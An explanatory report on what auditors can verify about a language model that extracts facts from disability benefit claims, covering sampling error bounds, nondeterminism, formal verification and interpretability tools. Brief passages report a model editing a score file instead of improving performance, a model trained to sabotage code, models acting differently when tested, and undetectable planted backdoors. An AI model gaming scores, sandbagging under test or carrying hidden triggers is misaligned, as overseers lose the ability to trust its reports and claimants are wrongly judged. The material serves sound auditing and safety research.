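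### Concepts that don't fit a variable

Some legal concepts are hard to turn into variables. Suppose a claimant loses her payments for missing an appointment unless she had "good cause". An engine can store "good cause" as yes or no, but somebody has to decide which it is, and that is the question in dispute. If the language model decides during extraction, an opaque model has settled the legal question before the rules run. The trace would record its judgement as a fact, in the same format as her date of birth.

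The agency can reduce this problem by having the model extract more specific facts, such as whether she was in hospital that day and whether she phoned beforehand. A caseworker can then decide whether those facts amount to good cause. This makes the system less automatic, but it leaves the judgement with someone who has to give reasons for it.

Smaller facts are also easier to show to the applicant. Before deciding the claim of the woman with the spinal condition, the agency could send her one page listing the facts the model had extracted, with the sentence each came from. If she saw "Walking distance: 200 metres" and it was wrong, she could correct it in a minute, without understanding language models or Bayesian networks. The agency would have to check her correction against the evidence, because some applicants would be tempted to change facts in their own favour. Few would report a mistake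 that already helped them, and she could not easily spot a relevant page that the model had overlooked.

Her case would be difficult even with perfect extraction if the engine accepts only one distance, because her physiotherapist gave two, one for good days and one for most days, and both are true. The form could have a box for each, but then the table would need a rule for combining them, such as using the distance that applies on more than half of all days. Choosing that rule is a legal question, and the agency should settle it openly before any model reads her file.

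## What can be verified about the language model itself?

The points table determines the decision, but the benefit agency still depends on a language model to read the file. An auditor certifying the model can test it on cases with known answers, check whether it gives the same answer when a case is repeated, look for a mathematical proof about its behaviour, or examine its internal workings.

### What 3,000 correct answers show

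Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 old claims at random, has people establish the right walking distance in each, and finds that the model got every one right. The model may still make rare errors that happened not to turn up. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

When p is 0.1%, this comes to about 5%. A higher error rate would make a clean test even less likely, so she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. After n independent cases without an error, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. A single error among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

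At an agency that decides a million claims a year, an error rate of 0.1% means 1,000 misread distances. The limit also applies only to claims drawn from the same mix as the test. Suppose the model misreads 0.02% of typed reports and 4% of handwritten ones. If 1% of reports are handwritten, the overall error rate is about 0.06%. If the agency then starts handling claims from another region and the handwritten share rises to 20%, the error rate rises to about 0.8%, although the model hasn't changed.

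A clean result overall is weak evidence about a small group. If only 30 of the 3,000 claimants have an illness that fluctuates from day to day, the limit for that group is about 10%. To lower it to 0.1%, the auditor would need 3,000 such claims, and she would have to draw about 300,000 claims at random to find that many. She would do better to search for them deliberately and report that group's result separately. Thirty files that one clinic wrote from the same template would provide less evidence than 30 independent cases.

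Some models also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, so good results may not carry over to real claims.

### Getting the same answer twice

Setting a control called temperature to zero turns off the random choice of words, so the software always takes the most probable token (a word or part of a word). Even then, the same file often produces different outputs, although in theory it should always produce the same one. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

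The differences start with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects their results.

A provider's server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds the numbers for each request. The output for the applicant's file can therefore depend on how busy the server was. When two text fragments have almost equal probabilities, a tiny rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text may then differ. Thinking Machines Lab found that an identical batch gives an identical result when a typical language model generates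 text. The variation therefore doesn't come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which engineers had often blamed.

The lab rewrote the operations so that the batch size no longer affected the order, and all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test, the best version of the fix took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, builds on this work. An agency could use such software if it runs its own model, but if it buys a commercial service, it depends on what the provider offers.

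The fix doesn't make answers repeatable on different equipment. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics chips can change a model's answers too. The problem is worse in reasoning models, where a small early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought. The agency's trace should therefore record the hardware and software as well as the model version.

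With those records, an auditor could rerun the claim and confirm that the logged input produces "200 metres". The rerun would expose any change somebody had made to the output in the trace. But a repeatable model could still misread the physiotherapist's letter the same way every time.

A provider's update replaces the model that the auditor tested, so her 3,000 correct answers are evidence about the old weights. The new version might be more accurate on average and still fail on claims that the old one read correctly. The agency can easily rerun the same 3,000 files, since it already has the right answers. However, if its developers keep adjusting their instructions to fix failures on those files, a good score on them gradually stops being evidence about new claims. Checking 3,000 new files at 20 minutes each would take staff 1,000 hours. An agency that can't spare that time after every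 update could insist on a contract that keeps the tested version available, or use a model whose weights it holds itself.

### Proofs that cover every input

Formal verification means proving that a property holds for every input in a stated set. Suppose one unit of a neural network computes max(0, 2x − y), where x lies between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1. Its smallest possible output is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 and its largest is 2 × 2 − 0 = 4. This proves that the output never exceeds 4, which testing individual inputs could not do because there are infinitely many of them.

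A verification program can carry such ranges through a network layer by layer, but the ranges tend to become too wide. For example, if two units always output the same value, their difference is 0, but a program that tracks only that each output lies between 1 and 2 will compute a range of −1 to 1 for the difference. The program can narrow the range by splitting the problem into cases according to whether each unit is on or off, but the number of cases can double with every unit.

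In one of the best-known successes, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked properties of the neural networks in ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 hidden units. One property was that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Later programs can handle image classifiers with millions of weights, typically proving that small changes to the pixels of one particular picture can't change its label. Researchers have also proved that small text classifiers keep the same answer when one or two words of a sentence change slightly.

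These networks are tiny compared with a language model that has hundreds of billions of weights, and the properties are much simpler than the one the agency needs, which is that the model always extracts the right distance. Proving that would require an exact definition of "the right distance" for every possible medical letter. If a programmer could write that definition as a working procedure, the agency could use it instead of the model.

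### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from networks to their effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

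This approach doesn't require anyone to understand the network's weights. For example, an opaque system could propose a plan along with a proof that the plan is safe. Because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, a simple program could check it and block the plan if the proof fails.

Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, so its conclusion applies to the world only as far as its model of the world is accurate. He doubts that anyone can model people and societies in enough detail, or collect enough data about their current state, to prove that an AI system won't harm them. Writing the specification is also difficult, since there is no agreed mathematical definition of harm.

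The benefit agency would face both problems. To prove that its software never refuses an eligible claimant, it would need a formal definition of eligibility and a model that links the words in a medical file to what a woman can do on most days. If that model assumed that doctors always record the usual distance, the agency could refuse her despite a valid proof.

Engineers certify bridges with simplified models and a wide margin for error, and a supporter could reply that a world model can likewise be cautious without being complete. This is less convincing for disability claims, because people disagree about what the statute means, whereas engineers can measure the loads on a bridge. The agency can still prove narrower statements about the code around the language model, such as that no refusal goes out until a caseworker approves it.

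### Tracing one medical answer

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out what computation a network performs from the numbers inside it. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to many unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku by training a second network to imitate much of its computation. The second network uses 30 million components called features, which often correspond to concepts people can name, and only a few are active at a time. The researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. They then use circuit tracing to draw a graph of how the active features influence one another between the prompt and the answer.

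One prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. It asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model answered "visual disturbances", which are a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, but in the graph, the features for pregnancy and blood pressure contributed most to activating features for it, which in turn activated features for its other symptoms. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active.

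The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features in Claude itself. The most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders. This intervention test inside the language model supports a claim that an auditor could certify, that an internal representation of preeclampsia helped produce Claude's initial answer. Claude had also mentioned preeclampsia in its written rationale, but the rationale alone couldn't show that the representation influenced the answer.

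Certifying that nothing else influenced the answer is much harder. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The medical cases also had textbook symptoms. In one, a man had swollen ankles and was short of breath, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. That question helps tell two heart conditions apart, but the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two.

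A trained researcher can usually get the overall picture from a graph in one or two hours, but follow-up experiments take longer. An auditor could spend that long on a few disputed claims, but not on every claim. Lindsey and colleagues write that even if their methods found no problem, that would be only weak evidence that a model is safe, because the methods could easily miss one.

### Words that a model doesn't write

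A newer method gives results that are easier to read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for internal patterns that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is

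scores = W × J × h

Here h is the list of numbers at one point inside the model. J is the average effect of small changes in those numbers on the model's final layer, measured over 1,000 sample texts. W is the model's own table for converting the final layer into word scores. The readout consists of the highest-scoring words.

*A global workspace in language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test in which researchers asked Claude to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the J-lens readout, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

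The lens can also reveal misconduct. During an audit before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the readout. Researchers had trained another model to sabotage code, and its readout contained "secretly" and "fraud" even on ordinary requests where its output looked unremarkable.

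However, these patterns account for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. When the researchers removed the most active ones, multi-step reasoning almost disappeared, but Claude still wrote fluently and found facts in passages about as well as before. The benefit agency's extraction step also finds facts in passages, so the J-lens may miss much of the computation behind "200 metres". It could be more useful for a module that weighs conflicting reports.

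The readout also doesn't show how its words relate. An auditor who saw "walk", "200" and "good" wouldn't know whether the model had connected the distance with good days or had ignored the qualification. The lens works less well for concepts that need several tokens, and some readouts make no sense to anyone. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for flagging transcripts that people should review, but they don't claim it is enough to monitor a model. A harmful behavior that training had made automatic might never appear in the readout.

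### How much to expect from interpretability

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the case for this research in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared the research's goal to a precise MRI scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model" (quoted in Reece, 2025). According to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic CEO wants to open the black box of AI models*, he wanted Anthropic to be able to reliably detect most problems in AI models by 2027.

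A month before the essay, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025). Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests with sparse autoencoders, a related way of finding features. The autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers, with weights learned from labelled examples. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads the team's work on language models, and his colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It argues for judging methods by measurable progress on practical problems and moves away from the goal of fully reverse-engineering a network.

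Nanda was more positive about the J-lens. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited, he reports reproducing the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another developer. He expects the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses. He also expects many false alarms and doesn't think it will reliably flag everything important, adding that "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar". If he is right, Amodei's goal was still far off in July 2026.

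The pragmatic approach suits an auditor quite well. She can test a probe on labelled cases, count its misses and false alarms, and report an error rate without understanding the whole model. But the probe must also be validated, with the same limits for rare groups and when the mix of cases changes. She would also have to repeat the validation after every model update, because new weights may represent the same concept differently.

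### What an auditor could sign

The agency can enforce some properties with ordinary code, whatever the model does. If the walking distance must be a whole number of metres, the software can block any output that isn't one, but this check doesn't show whether the number is right. The agency can also withhold a document from the model, though the model may infer some of its contents from other pages.

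For the same reason, the agency can't ensure equal treatment just by removing names. The auditor can compare error rates between groups, or change only the name in each of 3,000 files and see how often the extracted distance changes. If it never does, the rule of three again gives an upper limit of about 0.1% on the rate of such changes, but only for names like those she tried.

Testing can miss a hidden rule in the language model. If the model reports the longest distance in the file whenever the letter comes from one particular clinic, testing would reveal this only if the sample included enough letters from that clinic. Someone could also plant such a rule on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can hide a trigger in a classifier that no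 feasible amount of testing from outside would find.

| Property | Example in the benefit system | Status | Basis and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The distance is a whole number of metres | Enforced | Code blocks anything else, but the number may be wrong |
| Access to data | The model never receives the applicant's tax file | Enforced | Code withholds the file, but the model may infer some of its contents |
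| Average accuracy | Fewer than 0.1% of distances are wrong | Estimated | Tests on independent cases, valid for that mix of cases and that version of the model |
| Equal treatment | Error rates are similar for men and women | Estimated | Comparisons between groups and files with changed names, with wide margins for small groups |
| Reason for one decision | Why the model reported "200 metres" | Not yet established | Changing the letter or the model's internal features can identify some causes, but not all of them |
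| Absence of a hidden rule | No clinic's letters get special treatment | Not yet established | Tests and internal readings can find such a rule, but can't show that there is none |
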